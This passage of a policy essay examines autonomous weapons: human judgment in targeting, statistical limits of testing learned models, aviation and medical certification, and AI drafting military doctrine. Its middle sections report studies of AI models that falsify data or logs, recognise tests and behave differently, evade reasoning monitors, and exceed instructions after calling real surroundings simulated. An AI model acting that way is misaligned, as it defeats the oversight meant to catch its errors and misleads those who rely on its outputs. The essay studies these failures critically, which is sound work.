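South Korean companies have built gun turrets that detect people at long range, including the Super aEgis II and Samsung's SGR-A1, which was intended for the border with North Korea. The maker of the Super aEgis II has said that its original version could fire automatically, but that customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. An operator then had to unlock the gun with a password and give a separate command to shoot. With those safeguards, an operator watching through a camera makes the final judgment about a person at the moment of firing.

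If a sentry fired automatically, the last person to exercise judgment would be whoever decided that anyone in the zone was an enemy. The Korean border shows the risk of assuming this, even in one of the most heavily guarded places in the world. In October 2012, a North Korean soldier crossed it undetected and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. South Korean civilians also live in a farming village inside the demilitarized zone.

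Israel has placed remotely operated guns along its barrier with Gaza. Soldiers in a control room watch the video and fire the guns, so they can see a particular person seconds before shooting. But if their orders allowed them to fire on anyone who entered a strip beside the fence, they might recognize a farmer and still treat the question of whether to shoot as settled.

Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone in the last few hundred meters of an attack, so some drones in Ukraine can home in on a target after the pilot selects it on a video screen. Neither the ICRC nor the American directive considers a weapon autonomous just because it can do this. The pilot makes the last judgment about the person when locking on. A drone flying at 25 meters a second then needs 20 seconds to cover 500 meters. In that time a soldier could throw down a rifle, but if the link has failed, nobody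 can call off the attack.

This is still much closer to an individual decision than launching a weapon to search for people. The pilot has looked at this soldier and seen what he was doing less than half a minute earlier. But this is only true if the drone stays with the same soldier. If smoke hides him and the software locks on to the next person it detects, no human has judged that person. Armies could prevent this by requiring the drone to abandon the attack when it loses the target, although they would then waste some drones.

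**Drones that search an area.** The ICRC's position paper supported its proposed ban partly by observing that militaries used autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, which can no longer be assumed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that about two years earlier ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. Someone had selected the area, and AI identified the targets within it. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

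Kokhanovskyy's remark is not an order to a military unit, but a commander who launched the drones with that expectation would come close to denying quarter. The last human judgment was about the field and whoever might be in it. If one of the soldiers had pleaded with the drones, as the man in the trench did in 2023, there might have been no one watching who could drop him a note.

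## Can testing stand in for judgment when the system learns or is updated?

Anyone who authorizes targeting software like that used near Bakhmut is predicting how it will treat cases they have not seen. If the prediction is wrong, they have judged only what they expected the weapon to do. People can predict what a simple weapon will do by reading its rules, but they have to rely mostly on tests when the software learned to recognize its targets.

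### Rules that people can read

A ship's gun might follow a hand-written rule to fire at anything within three kilometers that is approaching faster than 200 meters a second. A lawyer can read the rule and ask what would happen if an airliner flew over, and an engineer can then add a height limit. This change leaves the rest of the program mostly as it was.

To train a model, developers give it a large collection of labeled images. An automatic procedure then adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the model makes few errors on those images. The developers' choices about what to strike are spread over the images, the labels, the weights and the training objective, a formula that determines how much each kind of error counts. As a result, nobody can find the definition of a rocket launcher by inspecting the weights.

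Approvers can still read some of these choices, and they should ask to. Suppose the objective penalizes missing a launcher ten times as heavily as attacking a civilian truck. If the model estimates a probability q that an object is a launcher, the expected penalty is 1 − q for attacking and 10q for holding fire. Attacking therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%. The drone would attack trucks that its software rated 90% likely to be civilian. The developer who chose the number ten may only have wanted the drone to find more launchers, but an approver who saw that number could object.

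Learned models differ from hand-written software in degree. A large conventional program may have millions of lines that no single person has read, so engineers have to test it too. But when they find an error, they can usually trace it to a line and fix it. Someone approving a learned model has to judge it mostly by a sample of its behavior.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers show a drone 300 civilian trucks and it mistakes none of them for a launcher. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate because a drone with a higher rate would make no mistakes in such a test less than 5% of the time.

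For n trials without a failure, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. The table applies this bound to the 240 civilian trucks that crossed the district in the earlier example of a twelve-hour search. It assumes testers can run 100 trials a day.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on the error rate | Trucks wrongly attacked out of 240, at that rate | Days of testing |
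|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.24 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.024 | 300 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but an approver with only 300 failure-free trials cannot rule out two or three wrongful attacks in a night. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers who saw one would need about 475 trials in total to support a bound of 1%.

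The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers flew past the same ten trucks 30 times each, and the drone always gave the same answer for the same truck, they have the equivalent of ten independent trials, and the bound is about 26%. Developers can also undermine the result by trying again until they pass. If they build 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will complete 300 trials without an error. Testers therefore need fresh cases for the final version.

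The trials must also represent the conditions of use, because even a modest change in instructions can make a clean test record a poor guide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from the company that makes ChatGPT, includes an example. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. When the instructions explained the harm that bad data would do, the model falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on its falsification rate at about 1 in 6,700. Without that explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate more than ten times that bound.

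### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

If testers had tried a drone only in summer, a commander might easily avoid using it in snow. Other changes are harder to notice. If an aid agency brings in trucks with pipe racks on the back, the drone's error rate could jump that week while the operator's screen looks normal. Learned models can also assign high confidence to their classifications of objects unlike anything in their training data, so requiring the drone to refer low-confidence cases to a person would catch only some of these mistakes.

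Testing is even less reliable when an enemy can choose the cases the system faces. In 2017, a group of students at MIT printed a plastic turtle that an image-recognition model classified as a rifle from almost any angle. Testers who sampled ordinary objects might never find such a pattern, but someone who has found it can print a thousand copies. An enemy who captures one drone can search for patterns that fool it, and whatever works will probably work on every drone running the same model. Soldiers make mistakes too, but an enemy would rarely find one trick that fooled all of them.

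Testers can respond by hiring people to attack the system before the enemy does. This is well worth doing, but it produces a list of known weaknesses rather than an error rate a commander could use in a calculation.

### Updates after approval

The bound applies only to the version that testers tried, so a retrained version, strictly speaking, starts with no trials. Retraining may change any of the weights. A version trained on new pictures of launchers in snow could do better in winter but start mistaking milk tankers for launchers in summer. Wood and Hamilton (2026) warn in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to decipher.

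Testers can recover some of the trial count with regression tests, which rerun old test cases on the new version. If the model only has to label recorded video, they might replay all 30,000 trials overnight. The same bound would then hold for the new version, provided the developers had not trained it on those recordings. Replaying works less well for a drone that chooses its own route, since the new version might have flown elsewhere and recorded different things. Recordings also show only how enemy launchers and civilian traffic looked at the time of filming.

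Testers who can't repeat every trial might compare the two versions on a smaller sample. Suppose the old version passed 30,000 trials, and both versions give the same answers on 3,000 fresh cases. The versions disagree at most about once in 1,000 cases, so the new version's error rate is at most about 1.1 in 1,000. Confidence in that figure is lower, about 90%, because it combines two bounds. The old record adds almost nothing, because the limit depends mostly on the size of the new sample. Comparison still saves a lot of time when the versions disagree, because people can examine only those cases instead of all 3,000.

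### Who has to look again

The Pentagon's rule that a substantially changed weapon must repeat both senior reviews is hard to apply to retraining. The directive does not define "substantially", and it is unclear whether retraining the same model on new data changes its "algorithms". An armed service could argue that retraining changes only some numbers, although those numbers contain most of what the model uses to recognize a target.

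Smaller changes still require testing, with automated tools where feasible, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Lawyers must also review modifications. If an update gives the system a new operating state, the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much further testing to require.

In its December 2025 draft, the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, called on states to review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This suits learned models better than the American wording because it depends on what a change does, however small the change looks. But under either wording, officials often can't know whether an update has a substantial or significant effect until someone tests it, so they need some testing just to decide whether to hold a review.

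Legal reviews depend on test results too. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to examine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for this, and they publish few of the results. The United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. Wood and Hamilton point out that these reviews draw on the same evidence as the senior review and the testing. A lawyer who cannot read a model's rules needs test figures to judge whether the weapon can be directed at a specific military objective, and needs new figures when the model changes.

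### Faster models and fewer testers

The Pentagon has been reducing the time and staff available to produce those figures. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The later budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy called for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release.

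At 100 trials a day, 30 days allows for 3,000 trials. That would support an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but only if testers started on the first day and found no errors. Thirty days may be plenty for a model that summarizes maintenance records, as many of these models will, but it is much less likely to be enough for one that proposes targets. A model that proposes targets may also be changed without a new senior review, since the directive probably does not cover a stand-alone planning program.

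The Pentagon has a reason to hurry. Wood and Hamilton note that Ukraine has adapted its platforms and software within days, and that retraining a model on current battlefield data can make it more useful. But cutting paperwork does not shorten the tests themselves, which they say may take longer than a supplier needs to produce the next version.

### Learning during use

A weapon that keeps learning during a mission may fire using a version of its software that is only minutes old. Nobody has approved that version, and the weapon passed its trials with an earlier one.

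The December 2025 draft's limit on systems that significantly modify their own mission parameters explicitly included changes made "through real-time machine learning". This would cover a drone that lengthened its own search or added a new type of target. The limit less clearly covers a drone that revises what it counts as a launcher. Its mission parameters would still be rocket launchers, in this valley, for one hour, but it might now count fire engines as launchers and attack them.

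A force can avoid this fairly easily by letting drones record what they see and having people retrain and test the model afterwards. Language models are harder to freeze, because they can behave differently without any change to their weights. A model that keeps notes from earlier tasks might treat the hundredth proposed target more leniently than the first. Anyone who wants to approve a fixed version therefore has to freeze its instructions and stored notes too.

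### Models that recognize a test

Test results are also misleading if a system behaves differently during testing. Psychologists have long known that people may change their behavior when they know researchers are watching. AI researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being evaluated and is not in real use.

Newer models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models about 76%. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. These results show what models can do when asked, but they might not do it unprompted.

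Some models say without prompting that they may be in a test. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when people were testing it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined an earlier model, o3, using alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant to improve its abilities. OpenAI had also found that this reasoning influenced how often the released model misbehaved.

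In one of these tests, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. It misbehaved in 95.2% of samples late in that training but in only 0.7% by release. Over the same period, the share of samples in which it wrote about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not tell whether it had learned to be honest or to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. The absence of such comments is weak evidence that a model does not recognize a test, because every model studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished evaluation from deployment somewhere in its internal layers.

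Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI later added to its report that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

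OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers the next version. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that report, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading software that monitors its written reasoning, but it scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz suspects that similar scores now mean less than they used to, which seems reasonable if the newer model is better at spotting the tests.

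Researchers don't yet know how much this awareness causes the good behavior. They have altered the internal signals associated with it and seen models behave less safely. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that this alteration may act on safety behavior directly, in which case such experiments don't establish the cause.

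None of these studies tested a military targeting system. Their findings have little bearing on a seeker that only labels heat shapes, because it does not reason about why it is receiving an image. It may still perform differently on simulated images, but only because they look different from real ones. The findings matter more for language models that help rank targets, as Claude reportedly did within Maven. Military exercises are often easy to recognize because they feature invented countries and a war that started the same day. A model might propose careful strikes in the exercise and riskier ones later, and the officers who approved the model would have seen only the careful ones.

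The opposite mistake may be more dangerous, because a model that took a real war for an exercise might treat the people in a building as simulated. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, noted that in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, and had then exceeded their instructions.

One partial remedy is to run the model alongside human planners during real operations and compare its choices with theirs, without acting on its proposals. This would test the model on real cases, although it might still detect that nobody was using its answers.

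### Choices made by the supplier

The officers who approve a commercial model have usually made few of the choices that shaped it. The supplier chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse and schedules the updates. It also produces much of the test evidence, which can contain errors. For example, OpenAI had to correct some of GPT-6 Astra's published health scores 19 days after releasing the model because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

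These choices were part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. (In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.)

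Whoever was right about the restrictions, the government's argument raises a problem for its own approvals. If a supplier can alter a model enough to threaten security, it can also alter how the model picks targets, perhaps unintentionally. An approval that does not specify a version therefore leaves some of the judgment about future strikes to the supplier's engineers.

### Frozen versions, narrow tasks and monitoring

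Defenders of advance judgment can reply that armed forces can deal with most of these problems by keeping their own copy of a model, checking before each mission that nobody has changed it, and refusing updates until testing is complete. The clean trials would then apply to the version in use, although the conditions around it would keep changing.

They can also keep the task narrow. A model that decides only whether a signal comes from one of six known radars is less likely to surprise people than one that reads intelligence reports and suggests what to bomb. Testers can cover a fair share of the conditions the narrower model will meet, and evaluation awareness is not a concern. For a weapon that uses such a model, good testing can provide much of the confidence that people used to get from reading the rules.

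Monitoring a system in use adds real cases to the record, but the same arithmetic limits how quickly it can reveal errors. If an enemy trick raised the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, analysts would have to check about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If they checked only the strikes, at 40 a month, that would take more than seven months. But if the drone recorded its classification of every truck it passed, whether or not it attacked, they could check 240 in one night. To rely on monitoring, a force needs those recordings and enough people to review them.

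Wood and Hamilton would also start the reviews earlier, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies while engineers are still designing a system. An adviser there might have asked why missing a launcher counted ten times as much as hitting a truck. But the company would decide whether to seek or follow the advice, so a firm in a hurry could ignore it.

Freezing a version also carries risk. If the enemy has learned to fool the current model, keeping that well-tested version in use may be more dangerous than releasing an untested update. A force could release the update at once but require a person to confirm each target until the new version has its own record. At 240 trucks a night, the record would reach 3,000 cases in less than two weeks. It would be useful only if the people confirming the targets had the time and information to disagree, because reviewers who approve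 every target will never record a mistake.

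## What do aviation and medical-device certification show?

Civilian regulators also have to approve machines years before anyone knows what situations the machines will be used in. They have done this well enough that passengers on major airlines very rarely die in crashes. Certification is therefore the strongest working example of judgment exercised in advance, although it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

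### One failure in a billion hours

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner, the manufacturer has to work out how its systems could fail and how serious each failure would be. More serious failures must be rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out five classes:

| Class | What the failure could do | Highest acceptable average rate |
|---|---|---|
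| No safety effect | Inconvenience passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Add slightly to the crew's work | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Add significantly to the crew's work, perhaps injure people | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Overload the crew, or kill or seriously injure a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

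British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one a rate of one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each kind of failure and is not a prediction of how often airliners crash.

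Besides limiting the calculated probability of a catastrophe, the FAA requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure be able to cause one, however unlikely engineers calculate that failure to be.

Butler and Finelli (1993) explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show that software meets the target. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years. By the 3/n bound, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support a rate of one failure per billion hours.

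Combining several less reliable programs may not get around this, because the programs can fail together. Suppose three teams each write a program that gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, the programs run every second, and the aircraft follows the majority. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system will fail about once in 100 million hours if the programs err independently, but could fail as often as once in about 100 hours if they don't. Programmers tend to make the same mistakes. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

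An army that uses one AI targeting model to check another also cannot simply multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong, because two models trained on similar pictures of rocket launchers will probably share some mistakes.

Since testing is not enough, aviation regulators rely heavily on how engineers develop a system, an approach called development assurance. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished design meets them. The checks are more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse. This process does not prove a failure rate of one in a billion. Much of the evidence that the approach works came later, from decades of flights, and the FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

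The approval also has limits. The flight manual restricts such things as speed and altitude, and airlines must maintain the aircraft at set intervals. American manufacturers must report certain dangerous defects to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of identifying them. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The FAA can then order every American operator to fix a fault or stop flying the aircraft.

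### Neural networks in the cockpit

Trained models fit badly into this system. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of a program's code. But almost any input exercises every part of a neural network to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal very little about whether the network works correctly, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

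European regulators are writing general rules before they approve many applications. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025. As of September 2026, it had not responded to the public comments or published a planned second proposal applying the rules to particular areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. For now, EASA excludes learned components from the two most critical assurance levels and accepts only models trained on labeled examples before use. It is exploring systems that operate with no person present, but only in draft guidance (EASA, 2026).

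The FAA works case by case. In an early example, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, so the software has a low assurance level. Collins still had to describe the network, its training data, its test results and its operating conditions before the FAA agreed on how the company could show compliance. The FAA plans to begin with models that no longer change. Systems that keep learning may need new regulations or repeated certification, according to the FAA roadmap quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

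A joint European and American standard for machine learning in aviation was due in mid-2026, but EUROCAE, one of the two bodies writing it, still listed it as under development in June in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The first version will cover only less critical systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. Aviation usually relies on a good development process as a substitute for testing, but that process may be weaker evidence when the system is learned.

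The Pentagon's 30-day goal for deploying new commercial models looks hasty by comparison, since errors by a model that helps choose targets could do far more harm than a poorly chosen cruising altitude.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device for a stated intended use. For example, a company might get authorization for software that helps radiologists find bleeding in adults' brain scans, but could not market it for children. But doctors may generally use a device in other ways if they think it will help a patient. The Pentagon's directive is stricter here, because commanders are to use a weapon only in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

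AI software is difficult to certify because companies want to keep improving it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a company can submit a plan to get future changes approved along with the original device. According to Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the plan must include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The company can then make those changes without applying again for each one.

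Suppose the FDA has authorized the bleed-detecting software for two types of scanner. The company's plan lists one future change, retraining the model to work with a third type. The protocol requires testing the new version on 2,000 scans that were not used to develop it. On each type of scanner, it must detect at least 92% of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients.

The company can release the retrained model if it catches 94% of bleeds and wrongly flags 8% of healthy patients on every scanner. If it catches only 90% on one of the old scanners, the company cannot release it under the plan, even though the plan named this change. To offer the software for children, the company has to apply again however good the test results are, because the FDA agreed only to a new scanner.

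The FDA gives up its chance to examine each new version before release. It has to trust the company to run the tests honestly, and the tests have to be the right ones. If the protocol had required only an average result across all the scanners, a version that had become worse on one of them might have passed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Both times, a false reading from one sensor caused a control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it.

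Boeing had added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling in certain unusual maneuvers. The original version could move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under a high g-force. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition.

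Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within about four seconds. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have barred the company from relying on one sensor. Indonesian investigators found that the assumption about pilots was consistent with industry guidance but wrong, and that it had helped make the single sensor seem acceptable.

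The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not simulated the failure that occurred, in which the false reading also set off several confusing alerts. A U.S. House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. Before the first crash, most airline pilots did not know about MCAS, although they were supposed to correct its failures.

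The FAA had authorized Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. It has delegated work this way for decades because it doesn't have enough staff to check everything. But an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Key FAA certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the increase in MCAS's power. The House committee also found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

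American and French officials thought the final Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. They may be right, but Boeing's safety case depended on crews responding as expected, so a crew's failure to do so is also evidence against that case.

After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In an internal analysis, the FAA estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Other countries then grounded the aircraft, the FAA followed, and the MAX stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months.

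Congress tightened the aircraft certification rules in 2020. The FAA now advises manufacturers to verify that crews will recognize a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably quantify the probability of a crew error.

### An enemy, secrecy and few repeated uses

Civilian certification works in large part because of an independent regulator, defined operating conditions, incident data and the power to withdraw approval. The armed forces could have a version of each, but it would usually be weaker.

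**Independence.** The FAA does not sell the airliners it certifies, but every official in the Pentagon's senior review works for the department that wants the weapon. Secrecy does not fully explain this, because a government can create an independent regulator within its own defense ministry. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. After a scathing review of how the military had managed the aircraft's safety, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority regulates whether military aircraft are safe to fly, not whom their weapons strike, but a similar body could examine targeting software. The 737 MAX case suggests that such a body would need enough staff to do that work itself.

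Defined operating conditions are harder to rely on in war because an enemy, unlike a storm, looks for what the designers overlooked. Armed forces can still define where a weapon may operate, and the definition will be most dependable where the enemy can do little to change the conditions.

Incident data are also scarcer for weapons. A fleet of 400 airliners, each flying eight hours a day, accumulates more than a million hours a year. If a force fires a missile 200 times in a war and finds no mistakes, the record shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%. Armies launch cheap drones by the thousand, but a crew that destroys the wrong truck may record a success, whereas an airliner crash is hard to miss. A force may learn very little from even thousands of launches unless somebody investigates the strikes afterward.

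A military has good reason to keep some failures secret, because an enemy could exploit them. But it can still let reviewers, lawyers and the crews who use the weapon read reports of those failures.

Withdrawing approval also does more harm in war. When regulators grounded the MAX, most passengers could take another flight, but a ship that loses its automatic gun may have no other defense against missiles. A navy might therefore be right to keep using a gun with a known flaw. Restricting the gun to waters without civilian traffic until engineers fix the flaw could be an option, and it is easier to accept than a complete ban.

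Airliners and weapons also differ in who bears the risk. Airline pilots travel in the aircraft they fly, and passengers can sue, complain to their representatives or refuse to board. The civilians a weapon might strike by mistake usually live in another country and have little influence over the people who approve it.

### What could transfer

Change plans look like the best candidate because they would help the Pentagon decide which updates require a new review. A plan for a drone that hunts rocket launchers could allow retraining on new pictures of the same launchers in snow. It would set a maximum error rate on cases not used in training, in both winter and summer. Adding a new type of vehicle would require a full review. A plan could also speed up some updates, such as a response to a new kind of decoy, because officials would already have agreed on how to test them.

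The rule against single failures could also apply to military strikes. No single outdated database entry should be enough to cause a strike on a school. A military could require a second, independent source. A photograph taken that week would qualify, but a second analyst's reading of the same entry would not.

As one acceptable approach, the FAA also suggests limiting how long a fault can go undetected, so that its failure rate multiplied by that time is no more than 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic could determine how often someone rechecks the facts behind an authorization. If the chance of a cease-fire or another invalidating change is 1% per hour, the limit implies a check every six minutes. Using this method would require a force to choose a limit, though it might reasonably choose a looser one.

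Armed forces could also copy the FAA's newer approach to assumptions about people. If a safety case depends on officers noticing bad targets, the tests before approval could include slipping known errors into their target lists. EASA (2026) similarly advises regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic, and recognizes that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

A weapon developed under aviation's procedures would not warrant the same confidence as an aircraft. Regulators trust careful development partly because millions of flights have shown that it works. A new weapon facing a new enemy has no such record, so documentation of careful development is much weaker evidence that it will perform as intended.

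Certification also leaves people to make some decisions case by case. An airline captain decides before each takeoff whether to fly in that day's weather, and has the authority to refuse. A radiologist looks at each scan that the software flags. Both can act on facts that nobody knew when the regulator approved the aircraft or the software, without reopening the certification.

Some medical devices act on a person without a new human decision. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, too quickly to consult a doctor. This is probably the closest civilian parallel to an autonomous weapon, and it shows that advance judgment can be enough when delay would be fatal. Much can depend on the settings, however. In a 2012 trial of 1,500 patients, led by the cardiologist Arthur Moss, devices set to respond only to faster heart rhythms, or to wait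 longer before acting, gave far fewer inappropriate treatments than conventionally programmed ones. Unlike a weapon's target, the person who receives the shock has agreed to the implant and stands to benefit from it, and a doctor who knows that patient has chosen the settings.

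## What happens when AI drafts the doctrine, the rules and the tests?

If software proposes a defibrillator's settings and a doctor accepts them after a glance, it is hard to say that the doctor decided in advance when the device should act. Armed forces face the same doubt when AI drafts the documents in which people are supposed to exercise judgment in advance, because that judgment is human only if people make the choices.

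Suppose an AI model drafts the rules of engagement for attacks on rocket launchers, and a general signs them after a quick read. The general is in much the same position as an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, except that a mistake in the rules can affect every strike made under them. If the draft leaves out an exception that matters in 2% of cases, and the army carries out 2,000 strikes, about 40 will go ahead when they should not. The officers who approve those strikes may check each one carefully against the rules and find that it complies.

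### What armed forces do now

U.S. Army doctrine is the clearest example of AI drafting in regular use. Writers at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate in Kansas use AI to find historical examples, edit prose and start drafts, according to Stenson's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026). Its contribution can be small, and in one case the writers kept one sentence of the three paragraphs a tool produced. KGUN 9's *How AI is helping US Army doctrine writers create training manuals faster* reports that doctrine writers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona have cut production time nearly in half.

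One of the Kansas writers gives AI 10 to 30 reports and asks it what they have in common, according to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*. Using AI this way can influence doctrine more than using it to edit, because a warning that appears in only one report may never reach the draft.

The directorate's head says people will review every line a language model produces. They have already found invented sources. In another case, AI based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual, and the user caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic. Doctrine writers may not be experts in every subject they cover, so they depend on the specialists they consult.

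The U.S. Air Force has a tool that drafts test plans and hazard analyses. In *From weeks to minutes*, Cloys describes a tester who used it to draft operational test measures, which had previously taken more than 20 hours. The first draft took less than two hours, with less than five minutes of human input at the start. Engineers must still review and finish these documents. More than 800 people are "experimenting" with the tool, so some of them may only be trying it out. In *Solving The Wrong Problem*, Bader (2026) describes an Army prototype that drafts evaluation plans.

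The Pentagon launched Agent Network, a system for operational planning, in June 2026. According to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), it turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds but leaves target selection to people. Two American commands also use AI to generate planning options. The commanders interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) mostly described logistics and routing, although the headline suggests that AI is writing war plans.

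Other planning tools are known mainly from trials. Developers designed Thunderforge to draft operations plans and orders, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Indo-Pacific Command then planned to use it in a tabletop exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). It is unclear whether any commander has issued a real order that it drafted. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, which also generates plans, as experimental.

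In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced plans in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. Evaluators rated 97% of the AI system's solutions viable, compared with 48% of the human planners'. But Richards and Arrington point out that the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand and that the trial lasted only two weeks.

There is less evidence about legal work. An article in JAG Reporter, a publication for Air Force lawyers, discusses using language models to draft documents and closing arguments while protecting sensitive information. It does not establish that lawyers use these models for weapon reviews.

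No public evidence shows that any armed force uses AI to draft rules of engagement. Forces keep many of these rules secret, so outsiders might not know if one did. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders faster adoption of AI and standard methods for testing it, but does not address whether AI may draft doctrine or rules of engagement.

### How a draft frames the choice

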